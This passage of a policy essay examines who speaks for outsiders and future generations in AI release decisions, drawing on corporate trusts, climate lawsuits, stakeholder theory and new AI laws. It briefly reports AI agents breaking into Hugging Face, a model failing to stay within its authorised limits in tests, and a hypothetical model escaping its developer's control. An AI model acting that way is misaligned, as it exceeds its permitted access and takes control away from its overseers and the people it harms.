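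Assessments of the Welsh system are mixed. The Auditor General for Wales found in 2020 that public bodies were applying the law but had to do much more to change how they worked. In 2021, a committee of the Welsh parliament blamed some of the slow progress on the government's habit of funding public bodies late and for short periods. A commissioner can do little about this problem if a council learns its budget only a few weeks before the year begins.

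Hungary's ombudsman for future generations had stronger powers. From 2008 the ombudsman could investigate complaints, demand documents and take part in court cases. Parliament elected the ombudsman, so the government could not simply dismiss one it found inconvenient. When a new constitution came into force in 2012, the separate office ended and its work passed to a deputy of a single general ombudsman. Hungary merged its other specialist ombudsmen at the same time, so the change may not have been a response to the office's powers. Still, the case shows that independence from ministers gives an office little protection from a parliament that can rewrite the rules.

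### The proxies at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two frontier AI companies have bodies whose stated purpose is to protect humanity's interests. The table treats both as proxies.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| For whom it acts | Humanity, over the long term | All of humanity |
| Who chooses its members | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors | Its existing directors |
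| Main powers | To elect, in stages, a majority of Anthropic's board | To appoint and remove the company's directors; its safety committee can halt a release |
| What it is known to have done | Chosen directors, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025 | Dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, when it was the non-profit parent, and took him back within days; promised $25 billion to good causes |
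| Who can check it | A large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company, which gives them some independence. But they can influence a release only through the directors they elect, who must also consider shareholders. Outsiders can't tell from the election of a director whether the Trust has changed a decision about safety. They would need to know what that director opposed and whether the company gave way.

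The OpenAI Foundation can act more directly, because its safety committee can stop a model. But it is less separate from the company. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. American states supervise charities, so their attorneys general provide an outside check that few corporate proxies have. As a condition of the reorganisation, they required the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

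The best-documented test of either body came when OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to remove Altman, the chief executive. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), he returned because of Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with money and computing, and because of staff whom the company could not replace. The paper calls such parties "superstakeholders", meaning stakeholders with a large share in the company's future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders but not from anyone else they had promised a share of the gains.

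The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but never publicly accused him of endangering anyone. Many employees may have backed him because they trusted him or thought the board had behaved badly. The dispute was therefore not simply between safety and profit. Even so, a power to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if most of the staff will leave when the board exercises it. Engineers who worry about strangers' safety could be the farmer's best allies inside the company, but in this case they helped to overturn a decision by the board that was supposed to act for him.

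### Whether anyone can speak for everyone

A trustee for humanity can easily misrepresent it. Two trustees can both sincerely claim to act for humanity, one supporting a model's release on behalf of patients waiting for a cure and the other opposing it on behalf of farmers. Neither can consult everyone they represent, so with such a broad mandate they may end up representing their own opinions.

Stone suggested giving a guardian for future generations a much narrower task, such as concentrating on a few calamities like an asteroid strike, or trying to prevent irreversible harm. This requires little guesswork about what people in 2080 will want. It also avoids the question of whether someone who is never born can have interests, because the task is defined by what the guardian should prevent.

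Stone concedes that every change is irreversible in some sense, and the death of a patient who missed a cure certainly is. A workable mandate for AI would therefore have to specify something narrower, like harm from which humanity could never recover.

He also offers a way to think about what we give up by being cautious. Suppose an acre of rainforest is worth $1,000 as farmland but only $700 as a store of genetic material for medicine and industry. Keeping the forest costs $300 now, but it preserves the choice in case scientists later learn to make much better use of the material, which nobody can restore once it is gone. The same reasoning favours delay when a company is about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the company can still publish them next year but can never take back the copies. The argument is weaker if people would die because of the delay,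 or if a rival will publish a similar model anyway.

A proxy with a narrow mandate has less to guess about people's preferences, but it still has to judge the risk. Two honest trustees could agree that they must prevent extinction but disagree about whether a release carries a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of it. They would need their own experts and full access to the company's tests. They might also do better if they could demand more testing or a delay rather than issue a permanent veto, because a permanent veto based on one mistaken estimate could do great harm. The patient would still have an advocate, since the company's commercial staff have a strong incentive to point out how a delay would harm her.

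Stone thought a guardian should begin with slow "time bomb" risks that no living group would press politicians to address, because people already have selfish reasons to prevent disasters that threaten them too. On that view, an AI catastrophe expected within years is not an obvious job for a guardian of the unborn. But a farmer alive today has no more representation at an AI company than a child who will be alive in 2080, and a proxy charged with preventing extinction would protect both.

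## Court rulings on future generations in climate cases

A court can order a company to protect people it has never dealt with if somebody brings the right kind of claim, and shareholders cannot remove a judge as they can a guardian the company has appointed. No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI company owes anything to future people. Judges in several countries have faced a similar question about climate change, which also endangers billions of people who have no dealings with the companies responsible.

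### What a claimant has to show

A person who sues over a future harm usually has to meet four requirements. She needs standing, which means a personal stake in the dispute or permission to sue for others. The defendant must owe her a legal duty. She must show causation, a link between the defendant's conduct and the harm she fears. And she must ask for a remedy that the court can order and that would help. People downstream of a polluting factory can often meet all four requirements. But a child who will be born in 2080 can't file a claim, so someone has to sue for her, and judges have to decide whether she can hold rights at all.

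Weston (2008), in *Climate Change and Intergenerational Justice*, answers sceptics about the rights of future generations by noting that the law already protects unborn people. Trustees must preserve a fund for beneficiaries who may not yet be born, and American ground leases can bind future tenants for up to 99 years. But a living person chose to create each of these arrangements. Weston also sets aside whether future generations have a right to be born. He thinks the non-identity problem has no force against whole generations, except after "some wildly improbable chain of cataclysmic events". Human extinction caused by AI would fall under that exception, so his theory offers the least help with the most severe AI risk.

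### Claims against governments

The first case in the table concerned logging, and the others concerned climate change.

| Case | Who brought it | How the judges treated unborn people |
|---|---|---|
| Minors Oposa, Philippines, 1993 | Children and an environmental group | Let the children sue on their behalf |
| Urgenda, Netherlands, 2019 | An environmental foundation | Relied on the rights of living residents |
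| Neubauer, Germany, 2021 | Mostly young people | Said they have no individual rights, though the state has a general duty to protect the environment for them |
| KlimaSeniorinnen, European Court of Human Rights, 2024 | Older Swiss women and their association | Relied on the rights of living people |
| Advisory opinion, International Court of Justice, 2025 | The United Nations General Assembly | Treated their interests as a guide to interpreting states' duties |
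| Juliana, United States, 2015–2025 | 21 young people, and a scientist as guardian of future generations | Dismissed the case without deciding |

Oposa comes closest to giving unborn people rights. The Philippine Supreme Court held that the children who brought the case could sue for later generations as well as their own. But the children had standing in their own right, so the court could have reached the same result without mentioning later generations. The decision only allowed the case to go to trial, and it cancelled no logging licences. The claimants did not pursue the case further.

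Urgenda had a much larger practical effect without relying on arguments about unborn people. The Dutch courts ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The appeal judges saw no need to discuss future generations, because people already alive would suffer from climate change in their lifetimes. The Supreme Court added that a danger can require action now even if it will take decades to appear and nobody can say which individuals it will hurt. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

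In Neubauer, Germany's Constitutional Court found another way to protect the future through the rights of living people. Germany can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide and still meet its climate goals. The court ruled for the young claimants in Germany because the climate law would have let the country use up most of that amount by 2030, leaving them to face drastic restrictions on their freedom afterwards. Claimants in Bangladesh and Nepal lost. Within months, parliament moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

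The European Court of Human Rights rejected the individual Swiss women's claims because none of them was exposed severely enough to climate change, but it accepted their association's claim and found that Switzerland had breached its members' right to private and family life. It let associations sue partly because future generations will bear a growing burden and cannot take part in today's decisions. Two months later, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough on climate. On the day of the Swiss ruling, the court also rejected a case brought by six young Portuguese people against 33 countries, partly because the human rights convention did not allow them to bring claims against states where they did not live. The same rule would be a serious obstacle for a farmer outside the United States who wanted to complain about American AI policy.

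The International Court of Justice advised that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. Its opinion is not binding and did not give future people a claim that they or a guardian could enforce.

In 2020 an American appeal court dismissed the Juliana case, holding that judges could not order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels, though it accepted that the young claimants had evidence of real harm and that government policy had contributed to it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. Young people in Montana won a narrower case under a state constitution that promises a healthy environment to "present and future generations". They asked the judges to strike down particular laws, which courts routinely do.

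### Shell's duty of care

Companies have not signed human rights treaties, so a claimant suing one has to base the duty on other law. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, relied on a Dutch rule against breaching society's unwritten standards of care. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Milieudefensie v Shell*, the claimants interpreted that rule using the Paris Agreement, human rights law and earlier Dutch cases on endangering others.

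In the best-known endangerment case, from 1965, a man delivering Coca-Cola left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café, and a customer fell in. The Dutch Supreme Court considered how likely somebody was to overlook the hatch, how likely an accident then was, how serious the injuries might be and how much trouble precautions would have been. This approach suits a small chance of very grave harm, because the gravity can make up for the low probability.

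In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order covered emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel as well as from its own operations. The judges let Milieudefensie sue on behalf of present and future residents of the Netherlands, but not the whole world's population, whose interests they thought too varied to combine in one claim.

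The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, and Houthoff's *The Hague Court of Appeal denies all claims in climate case* (2024) notes that this duty can exist even if no statute states it explicitly. But the judges could not set a percentage because, as TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell* reports, they found too little scientific agreement on how much any single company should cut. They also thought an order covering customers' emissions would be ineffective, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel it buys from other companies, and competitors would take over that trade.

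Milieudefensie objects that an obligation without a target is too non-binding, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That seems right, because Shell's duty gives the public's interest only token weight if no judge will say what would breach it. The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing in May 2026. The court will check whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained themselves adequately, and it will not consider new evidence. In *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*, Milieudefensie expects first an advisory opinion by the end of 2026 and then a ruling in the first half of 2027. The ruling could come as late as the third quarter, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). In April Milieudefensie also began a second case, demanding that Shell stop drilling for oil and gas in new fields.

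### Other companies in court in 2026

In June, a Paris court took a different view from The Hague's appeal court. Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, reports that the French judges required TotalEnergies to account for emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. According to Milieudefensie, in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had no influence over those emissions and that an obligation would achieve nothing.

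In March, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, rejected a case brought by three directors of an environmental group to stop BMW and Mercedes-Benz from selling new petrol and diesel cars after October 2030. According to *German court rejects climate case against BMW, Mercedes* (Muller, 2026), campaigners argued that high emissions could infringe the rights of younger generations. They hoped to extend the reasoning in Neubauer from the state to companies. The court found that neither the Paris Agreement nor existing legislation gives an individual company an emissions budget (Mondaq, *Climate change litigation cases against German car manufacturers dismissed*). The companies had obeyed every applicable law, and the court left climate policy to the legislature.

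American communities are suing for money rather than emissions cuts. *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026) describes a claim that Boulder and two Colorado counties brought against ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. The Supreme Court is now considering whether state law allows it. Even if a claim succeeds, lawmakers may undo it. In August, Verfassungsblog (2026) discussed the first national law to comprehensively rule out civil liability for harm caused by contributing to climate change.

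### A house below a glacial lake

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, a city below the glacial lake Palcacocha. The lake burst its banks in 1941 and killed several thousand people. Lliuya sued the German power company RWE in 2015, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the glacier and fill the lake. He eventually put RWE's share of global emissions at 0.38% and asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his property. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts the sum at roughly €17,000.

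Lliuya sued under a section of the German civil code that lets owners stop interference with their property. In May 2025 the appeal court in Hamm accepted most of his legal argument. The court's summary in its *Rechtsprechungsübersicht* (Oberlandesgericht Hamm, 2025) states that the law does not in principle rule out an emitter's liability for climate damage, and that the distance between Germany and Peru is irrelevant. So a farmer on another continent may be able to sue a company even when he could not bring a human rights claim against the government of its country.

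RWE argued that its share of emissions was too small to matter. The judges answered that every emission adds to the danger, and that RWE's share was large compared with other emitters'. Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) explains that this comparison also addressed the worry that everyone would sue everyone, because ordinary households and farms emit far too little to be liable. The judges found that fossil fuel companies could have foreseen the danger by the mid-1960s. They also rejected RWE's defence that it had obeyed environmental law, since private law can require more.

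That last point is open to dispute. The Bundestag's *Klimaklage gegen RWE* notes that appeal courts in Munich and Stuttgart had dismissed other climate claims because the companies had broken no law. Those were the BMW and Mercedes cases, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the decisions in 2026. Other German courts are also free to disagree with the Hamm court.

Lliuya still lost. Court-appointed experts estimated that a flood from the lake had about a 1% chance of reaching his house within 30 years. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) adds that the water would have risen no higher than 20 centimetres, too little to damage the house. Lliuya's own expert put the chance at 10% or even 20% and thought the court's experts had neglected the effect of thawing permafrost on the rock.

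### How the court treated a 1% risk

Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025) held that the more important the threatened interest is, the less likely the harm needs to be, rather than setting 1% as a general threshold. A danger to life would therefore justify an order at a lower probability than a danger to a house. This part of the reasoning seems much more helpful to anyone worried about an AI catastrophe than the rest.

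The judges required a concrete danger rather than a theoretical one. Lliuya's side wanted to raise the risk estimate by a general "climate factor" because warming destabilises mountains. The court refused because it needed evidence about these particular slopes. Its experts had planned to drill into the rock to look for permafrost, but they had no permit and the cost was too high. Surveys in which AI researchers estimate the chance of extinction resemble the climate factor because they do not concern any particular model. A company's test showing that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen would be closer to what the court wanted. But the claimant has to prove the danger, and the company holds the test results.

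Verfassungsblog criticises the 1% figure because the experts extrapolated from past ice falls without adjusting for scientists' expectation that such events will become more common. The experts also left out rockfalls. The same method would be worse for AI, because there has been no AI catastrophe to count, so the estimate would be zero.

The court would not look more than 30 years ahead. It noted that the lake had changed drastically every few decades, and doubted that anyone could predict its state further ahead. A child born in 2080 would fall outside that period. A different danger might justify a different period, but few people would claim to predict AI as reliably as engineers can predict a lake.

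The judges also refused to apply the 100-year flood standard that German law uses to assess public authorities. Authorities have a general duty to protect the public, whereas a private owner can complain only about a specific threat to his property. The judges therefore demanded much stronger proof from Lliuya than they would from someone suing a town council for negligence.

Lliuya's claim also concerned only his own property. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, each claimant faces a tenth of the probability he faced, though the harm would be far worse. A judge applying a rule like this to one person's case might never add up the expected deaths across humanity. Collective claims fit the problem better because judges can consider the danger to a whole population, as the Dutch judges did in Urgenda.

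### Whether an AI company could lose such a case

Climate claimants can point to measured warming and to carbon dioxide that a company has already emitted. The probability of an AI catastrophe is still disputed, and it would have no victims until it happened. German courts do not hear purely theoretical disputes, and Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) explains that Lliuya's claim passed this test because RWE had already emitted the gases. A claim about a model that a company has only announced might fail it.

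Causation also differs between climate and AI cases. Each power station adds a little to global warming, so a court can assign each company a share of the responsibility. An AI catastrophe might come from a single model, with most other companies contributing nothing, and nobody can know beforehand which model it will be. If people survived the catastrophe, causation might be easier to prove than in a climate case, unless a terrorist's use of the model complicated it.

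Some legal hurdles are lower for AI. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so there is little risk of everyone suing everyone. Those companies would also struggle to claim they could not have foreseen the danger, because their own executives and safety reports describe it. A judge might not need a figure like Shell's 45%, because she could order a particular test or delay a release until outside experts had checked the model. The company would reply that a rival will release a similar model anyway. The Hague's appeal court accepted a version of that argument for fuel, but the argument is weaker if the company's model is more dangerous than its rivals' or if nobody else is close to releasing one.

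The closest precedents are lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American work on the collider because they feared it would destroy the Earth. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. Germany's Constitutional Court dismissed a similar complaint the same year, holding that the claimant had to show how the feared disaster could happen, however large it might be. Physicists had studied the collider's danger and dismissed it, but many AI researchers take the danger from AI seriously, so a claimant today could call some of the industry's own engineers as witnesses.

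The suits that AI companies face concern harm to identified people. In 2025, for instance, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. A ruling in such a case could make companies more careful, but it would not establish any duty to strangers or to people not yet born.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so judges or legislators would have to change the rule. The break-in at Hugging Face in July might qualify if the evidence showed that the same failure could have led to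 something far worse. A court would still have to estimate how likely that was, but it could examine a real incident instead of a forecast. Hugging Face would receive the money, and the farmer would benefit only if the risk of having to pay made AI companies more careful.

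## AI laws and whether the balancing belongs to governments

When Germany's highest civil court rejected the case against BMW and Mercedes-Benz, it left climate policy to the legislature. Some critics of stakeholder theory want managers to leave political questions to legislatures too. If an AI release endangers everyone, how much danger to accept seems to be a political question, which the people who run AI companies weren't elected to answer.

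### Why managers may be the wrong people to decide

Milton Friedman made part of this argument in 1970, when he wrote that a manager who spends shareholders' money on a social goal is in effect levying a tax and choosing how to spend it. But a manager who has no authority to give up a year's revenue for strangers' safety hardly has the authority to earn that revenue by releasing a system that might kill them. The argument therefore supports public control over dangerous releases rather than leaving the company alone.

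The economist Michael Jensen, like Elaine Sternberg, objected that stakeholder theory gives managers no way of ranking goals that conflict. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002), he proposed that managers settle every trade-off between stakeholders by asking what maximises the firm's long-run value. He accepted that this rule fails society when a firm can push costs onto outsiders, and he left that problem to governments. An AI catastrophe would be an enormous cost to outsiders, so on Jensen's own terms his rule is safe for AI companies only once a government has dealt with that cost.

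In 2004 the philosophers Joseph Heath and Wayne Norman looked at the history of state-owned companies, which governments had often told to serve the public as well as earn money. Managers could excuse losses by pointing to the jobs they had protected, and ministers struggled to control the firms even though the state owned them outright. Heath and Norman expected similar trouble in private firms that owed duties to all their stakeholders. An AI executive with a duty to humanity could defend any release by saying it would help patients, and any delay by saying it would protect everyone else. The comparison is imperfect, because state companies also suffered from political meddling and from governments that covered their losses.

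In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) ask how directors are supposed to balance stakeholders' interests. Should they convert every effect into money, including the company's contribution to global warming? Should they aim for the largest total benefit or a fair division of it? The paper found that supporters of stakeholder governance usually leave these questions, and the question of who counts as a stakeholder, to corporate leaders. Bebchuk and Tallarita think outside rules such as labour laws and carbon taxes protect people better.

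Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, and Colin Mayer of Oxford University want the law to require directors to balance stakeholders' interests against shareholders'. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that courts would still defer to directors' business judgement, and that outsiders could rarely tell an honest attempt at balance from a pretence. In their research with Kobi Kastiel on company sales, leaders made much the same choices whether the law required or merely allowed them to consider stakeholders. Judges could review each decision on its merits, but Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that even supporters of stakeholder governance want that.

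### What competition does to a careful company

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) also wants strong rules from outside the company. He compares business to a football match with a poor referee, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half to survive. He uses tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol to argue that shareholders in companies that sell harmful products often earn back more than they invested, even if the company never pays for the damage. He thinks AI companies face unusually strong pressure to be first, partly because large institutional investors want quick returns.

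One company's restraint achieves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two companies each plan to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and six more months of testing would halve that chance. If both release now, the total risk is about 2%. If only one waits, the risk falls to about 1.5%, and the company that waited loses customers to its rival. If a law makes both wait, the risk falls to about 1% and neither gains an advantage. A manager who would gladly obey such a law might still refuse to wait alone, for the same reason that some players in the pool experiment held back only under a binding vote.

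A law in one country leaves companies elsewhere free to carry on. Strine therefore wants the United States, the European Union and other rich countries to act together, since a dangerous system threatens people everywhere, regardless of where its maker is registered. He would also make companies strictly liable at first for harm their AI causes, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. If a subsidiary could not pay, liability would pass to its successive owners, and ultimately to individual investors if necessary. This would weaken shareholders' limited liability, but it could deter only disasters after which lawsuits would still be possible.

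### Duties that remain with the company

Even if governments should do the balancing, they are often late. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Governments also reverse their policies. Strine, whose article covers events only up to summer 2024, saw common ground between the EU's act and President Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

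A company's staff also see test results first and may understand a new danger months before any official knows what to ask. If they discover that the company's model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would be absurd for managers to wait for a statute before acting.

Companies also help write the rules. Strine objects that American companies can use shareholders' money to influence elections, and he says most of this spending is meant to win favourable regulation. He wants to require a large majority of shareholders to approve any such spending. In AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. If a company pays to weaken a safety law, it can't excuse itself by saying that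 strangers' safety is the legislature's job.

The management scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo argued in 2007 that companies operating across borders had already taken on a political role, because no single government could regulate them fully. They wanted companies to help fill the gaps in regulation while answering to public debate. One of their examples was the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber and divides its members' votes equally between economic, social and environmental groups. A similar council for AI could give outsiders a say in safety standards. But a timber company can leave the Forest Stewardship Council, and an AI company could presumably leave its equivalent as soon as a standard became expensive.

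Strine describes more modest duties that a board can carry out without deciding what humanity's survival is worth. Directors should see for themselves how the company's AI works and understand how it makes money. They should give a specialist committee, not the audit committee, responsibility for the harms most likely to arise from the business. Employees should be able to raise concerns, and their pay should not depend on sales alone.

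These duties fit well with public regulation. A government can decide how much risk is acceptable, while the company has to investigate the risk honestly, disclose it and not obstruct the people making the rules. Managers still face a hard decision when no rule exists yet. Jensen's and Heath and Norman's objections to vague duties apply fully in that case, but they don't justify ignoring the danger.

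### The record of 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor, a news site, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. This is close to what the competition argument predicts, although a company that prefers to continue also has an incentive to blame its rivals. The farmer who never uses AI had no say in the pledge and no way to object when Anthropic dropped it.

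In July employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither committed his company to slow down alone.

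OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in the same month. Bebchuk and Tallarita worried that companies would use promises of good behaviour to fend off regulation, and this request is some evidence against that. But supporting regulation in general is easy, and national rules could replace stricter state laws, so the test is which bills OpenAI supports and which it tries to weaken.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It resembles the Business Roundtable's 2019 promise to serve all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that most of the chief executives who signed that statement had not asked their boards to approve it, which suggests that they didn't expect to change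 much. The accord is more specific, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor far more easily than whether it treats its suppliers "fairly and ethically", as the Roundtable statement promised.

Companies did show some restraint without a law. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, according to Reuters, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Companies will evidently accept some costly delays despite competition. But OpenAI was responding to failures that had already happened or shown up in tests, and customers would not want a model that exceeded its instructions. A company has much less reason to stop when a danger is less visible and falls on people who aren't its customers.

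### Whom the new laws protect

The EU, California and New York have passed laws aimed at the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

| Law | Harm it covers | Main duties of large developers | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Test models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
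| California's SB 53 | "Catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Severe harm from the most capable models, on lines close to California's | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

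The EU's law is the most powerful, because the Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It is the most explicit about whom it protects, too. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", and the law's definition of those risks refers to a significant impact on the EU's market. The law was not written to protect a farmer outside the EU, but he still benefits if the Commission stops a model that could start a pandemic, since pathogens cross borders.

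California's definition of catastrophic risk covers people outside the state. Fifty-one deaths abroad would count if a model caused them in one of the ways the law lists, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. But the definition doesn't distinguish between a risk to 51 people and a risk to eight billion, and the law sets no maximum level for either. So a developer could comply by publishing a framework that tolerates a fairly high risk and then following it. A $1 million penalty is also trivial compared with a release worth $20 billion.

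New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. Illinois has passed a law on audits, which could address a weakness in laws that rely on companies' own reports. But if a company writes the standard it is audited against, the auditor can confirm that the company kept its promises but not that the promises were adequate.

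None of the three laws in the table lets the farmer sue because a company has endangered him. California protects employees who report dangers and lets them sue if the company retaliates, so an engineer has more legal power over an AI company's safety than the people she might be trying to protect. The American laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

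### Governments have outsiders too

Handing the decision to a government does not make it impartial, because governments answer to living citizens, or at least to people inside their borders, and their methods of analysis reflect this.

American officials weigh the costs and benefits of new rules under guidance from 2003, which Trump reinstated in 2025. They are supposed to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects on foreigners separately. Whose harm is counted can greatly change the result. Trump's first administration valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $7, counting only harm within the United States. Biden's administration valued it at about $51 at the same 3% discount rate, mainly because it counted harm worldwide.

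The same choice would matter for the AI company that could gain $20 billion from a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At the official American value per life, the expected deaths come to about $114 billion if officials count everyone in the world, but about $4.8 billion if they count only the 340 million Americans. The release would therefore pass a cost-benefit test only if officials left out deaths abroad.

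| Whose losses count | Highest chance of extinction at which the $20 billion release still looks worthwhile |
|---|---|
| The company's own | 1 in 50 |
| Americans' lives | About 1 in 240,000 |
| Everyone's lives | About 1 in 6 million |

A purely national government would therefore be thousands of times stricter than the company, which is a strong reason to prefer public regulation. But it would still accept about 24 times as much risk as a body that counted everyone. That gap could be wider, because a government that fears losing a technological race may accept danger to gain military power, which does not benefit the farmer.

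People not yet born do worse, because the same American guidance normally discounts future losses at rates of 3% and 7% a year. At 7%, a $1 billion loss in 2080 counts as about $26 million today. Future people also can't vote against a government that neglects them, which matters most when protecting them means a long delay that would burden living voters.

A different form of Scherer and Palazzo's argument applies here. If the farmer's own government cannot control a foreign AI company and the company's government doesn't have to consider him, the company may be the only party able to protect him. In that case, its managers have a duty they cannot pass on to a legislature, though being in that position doesn't give them a reliable motive to fulfil it.

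### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An international agreement could reduce both the competition between companies and governments' neglect of foreigners. The most important talks so far are between the United States and China. In September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, in which the Americans used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese used "AI".

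In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both measures could help people everywhere. For example, a warning that a model had escaped its developer's control might let other countries protect their hospitals and power grids. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

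Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the two leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times gave a broader and vaguer account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which says Xi called for cooperation to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. BigGo Finance, a less established outlet, made a larger claim in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reports that the leaders agreed to establish such guardrails. The two governments would have to publish the terms before anyone could check whether they were keeping them.

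A rule about military decisions would make one route to catastrophe less likely, but it would not stop a company from releasing a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, or from training a system it can't control. The United States and China also kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

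A deal between two governments would still give most people no say. Almost three-quarters of the world's people live outside China, the United States and the European Union. The United Nations agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue open to all its members, but neither can stop the release of an AI system.

Environmental law offers a model with more force. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that could seriously damage its neighbours' environment must notify them, share its assessment and let their public comment on the same terms as its own. A similar treaty for AI would require the United States or China to tell other governments about a dangerous model before releasing it and to take account of their objections. The farmer's government could then choose to speak for him, though under Espoo's rules the country planning the project still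 makes the final decision.
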